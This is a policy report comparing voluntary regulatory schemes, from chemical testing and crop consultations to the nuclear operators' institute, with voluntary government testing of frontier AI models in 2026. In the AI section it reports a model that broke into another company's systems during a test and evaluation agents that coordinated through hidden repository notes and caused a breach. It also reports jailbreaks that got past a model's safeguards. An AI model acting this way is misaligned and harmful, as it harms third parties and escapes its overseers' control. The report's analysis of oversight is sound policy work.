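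Nearly all developers took part, but the data they submitted was not always good. In 2003 Doug Gurian-Sherman, then at the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, reviewed 14 of the FDA's files. The agency had asked for more data in six of them, and the company had not supplied it in three of those cases. He also found errors that the FDA's reviewers had missed. The FDA runs no tests of its own in these consultations and usually works from the company's summaries, so a developer can take part every time and still decide how much the agency sees.

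### Food ingredients and cosmetics

The FDA's voluntary approach has worked less well for other food ingredients. A 1958 law requires approval for food additives but exempts substances that experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS). A company can decide for itself that its ingredient qualifies, without telling anyone. Since the late 1990s, the FDA has invited companies to send it a notice explaining their reasoning. If the agency raises doubts, the company can withdraw the notice, and the law does not automatically bar the ingredient from sale.

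By 2025 companies had filed more than 1,000 notices, about 75 a year. Nobody knows how many ingredients went on sale without one. In 2014 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, found 275 chemicals from 56 companies that appeared to be on sale without a notice. The group could search only for products that companies advertised, so the real number is probably higher.

One such ingredient was tara flour, a protein-rich powder made from the seeds of a South American tree. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen meal that contained it. The FDA had received no notice about tara flour, and in 2024 it concluded that the ingredient did not qualify as GRAS.

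In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore a rule that would make the notices compulsory. Later that year the government's regulatory agenda listed a proposal to do so.

Cosmetics companies had even less reason to volunteer. From the 1970s the FDA ran a voluntary register of factories and products, but companies could not use registration to suggest that the agency had approved anything, so they had nothing to show customers. In December 2022 Congress made registration compulsory. According to the FDA, companies had listed about 35,000 products under the voluntary program, and nearly 590,000 under the new law by January 2025. The two systems may count products slightly differently, but that could hardly explain most of a seventeenfold difference.

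### Does high participation need a reward or a threat?

| Scheme | What the agency wanted | Participation | What the agency did about the rest | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Production Volume Challenge (US, 1998) | Basic hazard data | Sponsors for 88% of eligible chemicals, final data for 44% by 2007 | Test rules for 16 of 265 orphans by 2007, more later | Congress strengthened the EPA's testing powers in 2016 |
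| Nanomaterials (UK, 2006–08) | Existing data on uses and risks | 13 submissions | Considered a mandatory scheme | Government leaned toward another voluntary scheme |
| Nanomaterials (US, 2008–09) | Existing data, and new tests from some companies | About 10% of commercial materials, four companies willing to test | Nothing compulsory for eight years | Mandatory reporting rule in 2017, without new tests |
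| Engineered crops (US, since 1992) | Summary of safety data before sale | Nearly complete | Proposed mandatory notice in 2001 | Still voluntary |
| GRAS food ingredients (US, since the late 1990s) | Reasons for considering an ingredient safe | Over 1,000 notices, many ingredients missing | Little, unless a problem came to light | Work on mandatory notices began in 2025 |
| Cosmetics (US, 1970s–2023) | Registration of factories and products | About 35,000 products | Nothing compulsory | Mandatory under a 2022 law |

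These cases broadly fit the claim that companies take part in large numbers only if they get a private reward or face a legal threat the agency can carry out. Crop developers had both incentives, while cosmetics companies and most nanomaterial makers had neither, and few of them volunteered.

The claim fits the chemicals less well. The EPA could barely use its threat, yet companies sponsored most of the list. A weak threat was apparently enough to get a promise when the promise was easy to make, but not enough to get the work done on time. Japan's nanomaterial survey fits the claim even less well, because patient consultation and a narrow set of questions seem to have been enough there.

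The number of companies also matters, though its effect is hard to separate from the other explanations. A few large firms develop most engineered crops, and everyone in the business would notice a new crop that had skipped the FDA. Thousands of companies sell food ingredients or cosmetics, and many nanomaterial makers were start-ups without a regulatory department. Crops and food ingredients are the fairest comparison, since the same agency asked for similar information under the same food law. But they differ in both the rewards and the number of companies, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

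Frontier AI resembles crops in having few developers, all of them well known, but it has no equivalent of the grain traders. If large customers such as banks and hospitals refused to buy a model until a government evaluator had tested it, a developer would have a commercial reason to take part whatever Congress did. A foreign government could have the same effect by requiring similar tests. Without such pressure, the experience with chemicals is probably the better guide, and it suggests that many developers would sign and that some would then be slow to do what they had agreed to.

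### How a working model differs from a file of data

In all of these schemes, the companies chose the studies and the agency read them. Denison worried that a company could rely on a computer estimate if the estimate cleared a chemical, and order a laboratory test only if it looked bad. The chemical data also followed an international checklist that was nearly 20 years old and left out newer concerns, such as damage to the hormone system. An evaluator with a working AI model depends less on the developer's choices, because it can run its own tests, follow up anything odd, and look for dangers that nobody had thought of when the agreement was signed.

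For these reasons, access to a model provides better evidence than a summary, but that evidence goes out of date faster than chemical test data. A chemical stays the same, so a sound study from 1985 is still useful. A developer can retrain a model or change its safeguards the week after a test, and the result may no longer apply. Delays like those in the Challenge would make AI testing pointless, because the model would be obsolete before the tests were finished.

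Someone also has to decide how much a product can change before it needs a new test. Under the 2017 nanomaterial rule, a company that modifies a material must file a new report if it altered its process to change the material and both the average particle size and at least one of four listed properties shift by more than seven standard deviations. AI developers and evaluators have no comparable measure for models. A developer could therefore argue that its new model is close enough to the last one to need no further testing. The sponsors of the Challenge made a similar argument when they put more than 80% of their chemicals into groups so that results for one could stand in for others. Reviewers objected to the reasoning behind nearly half of the groups they examined.

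Handing over a model is also riskier for the company than handing over a safety study. A leaked study might help a competitor, but a leaked model could give away the whole product. A version without safeguards can also do damage during the test, as UK AISI's evaluations in July 2026 showed. Developers therefore have better reasons than chemical companies did to limit what evaluators receive.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to catch problems. Everything that sponsors submitted directly to the Challenge was public. Only Environmental Defense and a coalition of animal-welfare groups commented regularly, but Environmental Defense caught many weaknesses in the plans. After the industry abandoned its promise to keep an up-to-date public record of who had delivered what, Environmental Defense built the only one. Outsiders can't check unpublished evaluations of AI models this way, so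 if a government evaluator overlooks something, or a developer quietly stops submitting models, the public may not find out.

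## When do voluntary schemes last, become law or decay?

The FDA's voluntary register of cosmetics lasted almost fifty years before Congress made registration compulsory, and developers of genetically engineered crops still consult the agency voluntarily after more than thirty. Few cosmetics companies joined the register, while nearly all crop developers take part in the consultations, so participation alone does not determine how long a voluntary scheme lasts.

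Five other schemes had more varied outcomes. European carmakers' promise to cut carbon dioxide emissions was replaced by a law, and a European code on disinformation became part of another. The EPA closed its best-known voluntary program after nine years. American nuclear operators have inspected one another since shortly after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It is still unclear what will happen to voluntary screening by suppliers of synthetic DNA.

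### The carmakers' promise of 1998

In 1995 the European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws, adopted a strategy for reducing carbon dioxide emissions from cars. It relied on voluntary commitments, better information for buyers and taxes that favored efficient cars, and set no legal limit, according to the preamble to the EU's later regulation (European Union, 2009).

Three years later the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometer by 2008. The target was 25% below the 186 grams emitted in 1995, with an interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a reference page on emission rules. The Japanese and Korean associations made similar promises in 1999, with a deadline of 2009. The carmakers hoped to avoid EU legislation, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to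 speed up CO2 cuts* (2005).

The target applied to each association's average, so no individual company could miss it. In *For once, some good news about car makers and CO2*, an editorial for the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E), Curtis complained that brands could hide behind the average. The agreement also had no penalty for failure and no reward for doing better. A company that spent heavily on efficient engines would share the credit with one that sold more heavy cars.

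The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010) gives the results, in grams per kilometer:

| Association | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 169.2 | 162.5 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 | 140 by 2008 |
| Japanese | 179.6 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 | 140 by 2009 |
| Korean | 184.2 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 | 140 by 2009 |

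The European companies beat their interim target but then fell behind. From 2003 they needed to cut 4.5 grams a year, but they averaged less than one over the next three years. By 2008 they had made about three-quarters of the promised cut. The Japanese and Korean companies came within 3 grams of their target, partly because a recession changed what people bought.

In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would legislate. European carmakers' average emissions fell by 14.6 grams between 2006 and 2009, compared with 2.8 grams in the previous three years. The faster fall looks like a response to a threat of legislation that had finally become credible, but T&E's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) also credits record oil prices and new car taxes based on carbon dioxide.

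T&E considered the failure clear by 2006 and thought it had inspired the binding targets. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2009. It set an average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 and fully in effect in 2015, 17 years after the original promise. It also set a target of 95 grams for 2020. The regulation gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and a manufacturer that missed its target had to pay a penalty on every car it sold.

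The regulation reduced new cars' CO2 emissions more than the voluntary agreement did. *Evaluation of Regulations 443/2009 and 510/2011 on the reduction of CO2 emissions* (Kollamthodi, 2015) attributed more than 65% of the fall to the regulation and 22% to the agreement. These are rough estimates, since national taxes and fuel prices may also have contributed. But average emissions had reached 126.6 grams per kilometre by 2013, two years before the 130-gram target took full effect.

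It was also much cheaper than officials had expected. Kollamthodi put manufacturers' costs at €183 a car, less than half the low end of a 2007 official forecast of €430 to €984. Firms deciding whether to honor a voluntary agreement have to guess what the law would cost them, and this case shows that such guesses can be far too high.

The law kept one of the agreement's weaknesses, its laboratory test, and the gap between test results and emissions on the road kept growing. The forecast was that drivers would save an average of €3,179 on fuel over a car's lifetime. Kollamthodi found savings of only €1,330 for petrol cars and €976 for diesels, and that gap was the main reason for the shortfall. Legislators who turn a voluntary program into law can easily adopt its flawed measurements too.

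### The disinformation code

The EU's code on disinformation became part of the legal system without first missing a target. Technology companies and others agreed on the first version in 2018. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, they strengthened it in 2022 to get it recognized under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

Twitter, soon renamed X, left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought it. The code had no penalty for leaving, but the Digital Services Act was about to require the largest platforms, including Twitter, to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, among other things. The act applies whether or not a platform belongs to the code, and it allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

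In January 2025 the remaining signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, asked the Commission to convert the code. X was the notable exception among the major platforms (Agence Europe, *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part of European*). The Commission and a board of national regulators agreed the next month (European Commission, *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*, 2025). The conversion took effect on 1 July 2025.

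Joining the code is still voluntary, but regulators now use it as a benchmark for DSA compliance, and an independent auditor checks each year whether signatories follow it, according to European Interest's *European Commission sets up code of conduct against disinformation*. This deals with free riding more neatly than compulsory membership would, because platforms that stay out must still satisfy regulators but can choose how.

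Some signatories reduced their commitments as the code acquired legal weight. Google, for example, told the Commission in January 2025 that it would drop the fact-checking commitments before the conversion. Signatories could choose which commitments to accept, and those a company had accepted as a gesture looked riskier once an auditor was going to check them.

The signatories still report, and their reports for the second half of 2025 cover the war in Ukraine and the protection of elections, according to the European Commission. This shows that the code remained in use after the conversion, but not that people now see less disinformation.

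### Performance Track

In 2000, the EPA launched Performance Track, which it called its "flagship" voluntary program. A factory or other facility could join if it had a good legal record and set itself environmental goals that went beyond the law. In return, it got public praise, lighter reporting, a low priority for routine inspections and extra time to store hazardous waste.

Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, used case studies and a survey to compare members of the EPA program with similar non-members. They found no evidence that members were the top environmental performers the EPA claimed they were. Members differed most from non-members in their readiness to deal with government and community groups, so Coglianese and Nash called them "extroverts" rather than leaders.

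The program also stayed small. Only 783 facilities joined over its lifetime, and 547 belonged when it closed. Five organizations accounted for 142 of those, including 37 run by the US Postal Service and 28 by the company Forever Resorts. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox", in which programs with bigger rewards attract fewer members. An agency that offers only a certificate can admit almost anyone, but one that excuses firms from inspections has to be selective, and the paperwork and scrutiny put many firms off.

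Performance Track had some outside checking, with embarrassing results. In 2007 the EPA's inspector general, who audits the agency independently, reported that only two of 30 facilities had met all their commitments over a three-year cycle. In a separate sample of 40, most released less toxic pollution than their industry's average, but some released more. The EPA replied that many commitments were deliberately ambitious "stretch goals" and that the facilities had met over half of them. That was a reasonable defense of the members, but it didn't show that the program had caused the improvements.

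Critics then attracted wider attention. NBC Nightly News questioned in April 2008 how green the members really were, and the Philadelphia Inquirer ran a front-page story that December. Barack Obama became president the following month, and in March 2009 his EPA administrator, Lisa Jackson, announced the end of the program, saying it came from "a different era". Members lost their lighter inspection and reporting requirements, and no new law replaced the program.

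Performance Track had survived an earlier change of government, when the Bush administration kept the program it inherited from the Clinton administration and ran it for eight years. When the government changed again in 2009, the program had also lost support among EPA staff, some of whom wanted to spend the money on enforcing regulations, and its supporters had no convincing results to defend it with. The EPA closed Climate Leaders, another prominent voluntary program, in 2010. In that case, an official cited new compulsory reporting of greenhouse gases, so a legal requirement had replaced part of the program.

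A program with few public results can last as long as nobody in charge objects to it. AI testing agreements might have few public results even if they work well, because the findings are mostly secret. If a new administration disliked the agreements, people outside the government and the companies could offer few specific arguments for keeping them.

### The nuclear operators' institute

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter recommended an industry safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. INPO still operates and has a better reputation than almost any other case of self-regulation.

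*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's standard history, takes its title from the situation of nuclear operators after Three Mile Island, when an accident at any company could turn the public against every reactor in the country. The chemical industry faced a similar danger after Bhopal, but its Responsible Care program produced much weaker results. The nuclear institute differed from Responsible Care in four ways that probably matter.

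All US operators of commercial nuclear plants belong to it, so none gains an advantage by staying out, and there is no untested plant that could cause the accident other operators fear.

The institute also gives each plant a confidential numerical grade. Its inspectors work with experienced staff borrowed from other companies, so the people judging a control room have usually run one. James Ellis, who ran the institute from 2005 to 2012, lists confidentiality and industry pressure among the reasons it works. If a plant does badly, the institute can take its complaint to the company's board, and Wallace (2011) mentions executive changes and even shutdowns as possible results.

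Ignoring those grades is expensive because, as Wallace notes, they affect both a plant's insurance premium and its coverage. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, every operator also has to contribute if an accident at anyone's plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. In *Why is INPO far more effective than*, a blog post that is scathing about the government regulator, Devanney argues that the operators therefore insure one another, and that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Membership is legally voluntary, but a company that left would probably have to stop running reactors.

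The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs this system with its power to shut a plant. Peer pressure alone was not always enough. The institute had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the company's board that management's recovery plan was inadequate, and the top executives soon left.

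These features did not all work from the start. According to Wallace, some members challenged the institute during its first five years. Senior executives reviewed it and gave it more authority. It probably helped that the accident was recent and everyone understood how damaging another would be.

It is harder to say how much the institute has improved safety. Every operator joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members. Safety may also have improved because the NRC tightened its own rules after the same accident and operators gained experience. Ellis and Wallace are industry insiders, but the economists Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with finance, also credit the institute with thorough monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. They warn that some of its mechanisms can't be moved to another industry.

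One possible reason is that operators did not compete with each other, since most were regulated monopolies when they founded the institute. That explanation has become weaker because many plants have sold their electricity in competitive markets since the late 1990s, and the institute is still active. It helped prepare NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's latest report under an international safety treaty.

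Secrecy did not ruin the institute either, although researchers who studied Responsible Care concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from informed outsiders. The institute hides its grades for nuclear plants from the public, but other operators, company boards and the insurer know enough to punish a bad plant. Confidential AI evaluations could perhaps still have consequences if they went to somebody with similar power over the developer.

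After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a White House commission considered recommending a similar institute for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation. The nuclear case offers little support for replacing regulation with an institute, because the nuclear safety institute has always had a regulator behind it. That backing could weaken somewhat. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, asked for faster approvals and the removal of requirements it considers unnecessary in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025). If the NRC became much weaker, the safety institute's next few years would show whether insurance and peer pressure are enough.

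### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA let customers order a genetic sequence online and receive it by post. Most orders are for ordinary research, but someone could order pieces of a dangerous virus. Careful suppliers compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. A group of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and promised to do both.

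Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a supplier that skips it can be cheaper and faster. It may also attract the customers whom the others turn away. Carmakers that cut emissions reduced pollution even if a rival did nothing. Screening is more vulnerable to holdouts because a malicious customer needs only one careless supplier, and the other suppliers' screening then only forces that customer to look for it.

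Companies that screen orders can still miss dangerous ones, so a label showing that a supplier screens doesn't guarantee that its screening works. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the order.

The US government moved partway toward requiring screening by setting terms for the research it funds. In a 2024 framework, it told researchers with federal funding to buy from gene synthesis suppliers that screen, but the framework did not cover privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to add enforcement to the framework and to prepare a strategy for privately funded buyers, as AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* explains.

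On 29 January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, co-sponsored by Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). It covers every supplier, including foreign ones, that sells to US customers, and provides for audits and adversarial tests, in which testers try to get a dangerous order past the screening. Fines could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (PolicyRisk, 2026).

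In May 2026 PolicyRisk still listed the bill as introduced, the earliest stage. American suppliers will have no general federal duty to screen orders from privately funded customers unless Congress passes the bill or a similar one.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed the bill partly because many leading American firms already follow its standards. The law would cost those firms little and would remove the advantage of rivals that don't screen. Legislators also know that companies can meet the bill's requirements, whereas feasibility is often disputed when Congress regulates a new technology. But careful suppliers have been screening for about 17 years, which may have made a law seem less urgent.

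### Do voluntary schemes delay law or prepare it?

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, mention the worry that corporate initiatives crowd out public regulation. But they also cite John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, who argued in 2000 that a voluntary scheme that prevents a law can leave the public better off.

The argument starts from the cost of political campaigns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 10 to the citizens who want it, but organizing and lobbying for it would cost them 6. They would gain 4 overall, so if the industry voluntarily gives them slightly more than 4, they have no reason to campaign, and both sides avoid an expensive fight. If campaigning cost citizens only 2, the industry would have to offer more than 8 and might prefer to let the law pass.

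Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also studied toxic emissions in US states from 1987 to 1992. Industry emitted less per dollar of output in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which fits the idea that companies clean up when citizens could easily organize against them. But those states may have enforced existing rules more strictly.

In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, early self-regulation leaves society worse off because a regulator, not citizens, pushes for the law. Maxwell and his colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, which also depends on citizens not yet having paid to organize. A campaign group with staff and lawyers has already spent much of the money needed to organize, so it saves less if a voluntary scheme persuades it to stop, and it may lose the chance of a better law.

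People seem to respond to voluntary schemes roughly as the critics fear. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments testing whether voters, environmental activists and government officials supported rules on six environmental issues, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. Fairly modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

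A company that stays out weakens a voluntary scheme, but it also gives people a reason to keep arguing for a law. If the last holdout signs an agreement that demands little, participation will look its most impressive, and the public may lose interest in anything stricter.

In two studies of their own, Dana and Nadler found instead that a company's announcement about a practice such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs could increase public support for a law requiring it. People may take the announcement as a sign that the problem is real. The effect varied with political views. Malhotra and colleagues' results may differ because of how much the law would add. A law that requires everyone to do what some firms already do can seem like a natural next step, whereas a much stricter law can seem unnecessary once firms have made an effort.

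Companies sometimes want a voluntary scheme to become law. Dana and Nadler note that a firm may adopt costly measures in the hope of triggering tougher regulation, which would raise its rivals' costs. The leading DNA suppliers would benefit in this way from the 2026 bill, whatever their reasons for starting to screen.

A scheme can also both delay a law and improve it when it comes. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad model regulation over time and conclude that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. The carmakers' agreement fits this well. It probably postponed legislation for several years, but by 2007 the Commission had an accepted test, annual figures for the industry and proof that the promise was not enough.

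The carmakers had promised to reach a specific number by a specific date, and officials published the industry's progress every year, so nobody could plausibly deny it when the carmakers fell short. Performance Track's members chose their own goals, so even a finding that most members had missed some of their goals led to an argument about stretch goals. Voluntary schemes therefore seem more likely to lead to a law if they include a public target that the industry as a whole can fail to meet.

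### Conditions that affect what happens to a voluntary scheme

These conditions come from the five schemes above and from the chemical, nanomaterial, food and cosmetics programs. Most schemes combined several conditions, so no case isolates the effect of any one.

- A small number of firms makes it easier to notice who is missing. It probably helped the nuclear institute and the crop consultations, whereas thousands of companies could ignore the cosmetics register. It is not enough, since the European carmakers were few and still missed their target.
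- A credible threat of regulation has the broadest support. Carmakers' emissions fell faster once legislation was coming, the DSA gave platforms a reason to stay in the disinformation code, and the NRC stood behind the nuclear institute. Nanomaterial makers faced no such threat, and most ignored the EPA's request.
- Visible failures can create a scheme or end it. Three Mile Island led to the nuclear institute, as Bhopal led to Responsible Care's expansion, and the carmakers' missed target led to a law. The claim that a public numerical target speeds up legislation rests mainly on the carmakers.
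- Outside checks seem to need consequences. The nuclear institute's grades affect insurance and can cost executives their jobs, while Responsible Care's audits made no measurable difference. The nuclear institute is the only clear success here, so this condition rests on one case and one contrast.
- A private reward can hold members without a new law if it is large enough. This rests on two cases, nuclear insurance and the buyers who expect engineered crops to have gone through the FDA. Performance Track's rewards attracted only a few hundred facilities.
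- Political turnover can finish off a scheme that has few defenders. The evidence is essentially one case, Performance Track, which had already survived the change of president in 2001, as the AI testing agreements survived the one in 2025.

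## Which AI developers and models escape government testing, and does that undermine it?

By June 2026, only one large American developer was staying out of government testing by choice. Most models that escape testing do so because the framework doesn't cover their type, their developer is in China, or their developer is still using them only internally.

### Meta

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. It was the first model from the company's new Superintelligence Labs. Meta was known in AI for its open-weight Llama models, but it kept Muse Spark closed. Meta had no agreement with CAISI at that point, and neither did Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI. Those three signed on 5 May, leaving Meta as the only one of the four without an agreement.

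The Trump administration pressed Meta by email to submit its best models, according to The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), which relies on a New York Times report. Francis Brennan, a Meta spokesperson, replied that the company shared the goal of "robust and secure frontier AI" and expected to sign soon. The Next Web's own guess is that Meta may have hesitated because it was spending heavily on AI, a review would give outsiders an early look at what the money had bought, and a recent breach had already put its training secrets at risk.

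The government threatened no penalty, but Meta could see what the government was able to do to a developer. Anthropic found that month's order on foreign nationals so impractical that it switched off its two most capable models worldwide. This may have frightened Meta into cooperating. But Anthropic was already a member, so joining does not protect a developer from such orders, and fear of them is a poor reason to join.

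Meta cooperated more with the government over the following months, accepting the August framework and signing the September accord. Stan reports that in December Meta was among the companies that had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. But it still has no announced agreement with CAISI.

Meta's models have had some outside testing. In a cybersecurity evaluation involving Irregular, a private testing company, a misconfiguration gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet. The model then broke into another company's systems and made unauthorized changes, according to Nolan. A developer without a government agreement may still have its models tested, but it chooses the tester and decides what to do with the results.

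In September Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of its next model, Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). The name suggests that anyone can download the weights. If so, the model fell outside the framework Meta had accepted about ten weeks earlier. NIST lists evaluations of several Chinese models among CAISI's publications, but none of Muse Spark Open. CAISI may have tested it in confidence.

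### Open-weight models

Nolan reports two opposite views of what the August framework's exclusion of open models means for companies that publish their weights.

Being excluded from government testing could help developers of open-weight models catch up with the leaders, because they face no review and no wait. The exclusion also exempts the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But it could hurt open-weight developers if customers come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

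The second effect depends on customers knowing which models the government has reviewed and caring enough to pay more for them. Mostly, they don't know. The price difference can be large. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares pairs of models by their cost per task, on tasks that both could do reliably. In one pair, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. A start-up paying for millions of tasks is unlikely to give up a saving like that for a confidential review.

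A bank or a defense contractor might decide differently, especially if the government began to prefer tested models. CAISI already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's buying, to support evaluations during procurement. If a review became a condition of sale, developers of open models would probably ask to be included.

The first view looks closer to the truth for now, but the advantage is modest. Open-weight developers avoid a wait of at most 30 days, which closed developers can also avoid by declining to submit a model.

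The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but Constantin notes that this exemption does not cover frontier models.

### Chinese developers and China's own tests

Chinese developers are outside the American agreements, but they face government testing at home. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, oversees the process.

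A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what the company has to test. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A company can't launch a model that fails, so this requirement is much closer to a license than anything in the United States.

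But the Chinese tests mainly cover different dangers. Most of the 31 risks are kinds of unlawful or offensive output, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and violations of privacy. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The measures also apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that only published weights for developers abroad might not have to file.

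Commercial or reputational motives can lead a Chinese developer to do more than the law requires. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would withhold the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but no American agreement obliged it to wait.

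The two weeks apparently achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so they had an interest in how that comparison came out.

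### Small developers and unreleased models

A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the August framework. Smaller developers seem to worry more about being left out of reviews than about the burden of going through one. If "government-approved" becomes a selling point, uninvited companies can't compete on it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

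Leaving small developers out of testing probably reduces safety only a little at present, because few of them can afford to train a state-of-the-art model. However, a small company can download another developer's powerful open-weight model, strip out its refusals and sell the result without any evaluator seeing it. Most of the dangerous capability would have come from the original developer, so testing the original model before release would deal with much of the problem.

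Models in internal use are a gap in government testing, even at companies that have signed all the voluntary agreements. In early May 2026, OpenAI had autonomous agents evaluating an unreleased model. According to Nolan, the agents struggled with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes became a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. OpenAI's researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to this activity.

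A review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent that breach, since employees may have been using a model for months by then. The reported limits on staff access would apply only during the review. To cover internal use, evaluators would need to get access to a model when the company first lets it act on its own, earlier than developers have been asked to share one.

### What participants lose and outsiders gain

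A developer that takes part gives up staff time, some control over its launch date and some secrecy. The lost time matters most when a rival is close behind.

CAISI (2026) estimated in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that leading Chinese models were about eight months behind leading American ones. If an American developer waited the full 30 days and a Chinese rival didn't, the American developer would lose about an eighth of that lead, so the rival couldn't overtake it just by skipping one review.

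American developers compete much more closely with each other than with Chinese developers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, so an extra month could easily have changed which came first. The temptation to free ride should therefore be stronger among American developers than between them and Chinese ones, at least while Chinese developers lag behind.

A 30-day review delays a release by less than 30 days, because developers already run their own tests before a launch. Z.ai waited two weeks without any American agreement, and Anthropic chose to give Mythos Preview first only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. A review adds only the days beyond what the company would have taken anyway, which may be close to zero if the government and the company run their tests at the same time.

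Fears that testing will expose developers' secrets may also be somewhat exaggerated. When CAISI compared American models with GLM-5.2, it used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, with certain safeguards turned off. It did not need a copy of the parameters, which are what a thief would most want. But evaluators still learn what an unreleased model can do and roughly when it will be ready, and the August framework may give them closer access.

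OpenAI and Anthropic, the first to sign, kept their agreements through the roughly 20 months when their rivals had none. If free riding were destroying the agreements, these two should have been the first to leave. Three of the rivals then signed while Meta was still outside. By June there were five signers and one holdout, the same arrangement that was stable in the six-developer example. Unlike the government in that example, the real one was not satisfied with five and pursued the sixth.

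The steady membership is decent evidence that one holdout doesn't cause a collapse. It is weaker evidence that holdouts have no effect, because a developer annoyed by an untested rival could cooperate less without quitting. It could submit a model a week later than last time, or withhold the version that would interest evaluators most, and the public wouldn't know. Members may also have stayed because the agreements require little of them.

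In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause doesn't cover government testing, but a developer that would relax its own safeguards because of a rival might well cut back on government testing too.

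The reported interruption to UK AISI's testing came from the US government's request, not from a competitor's refusal to take part.

### Testing outsiders after release

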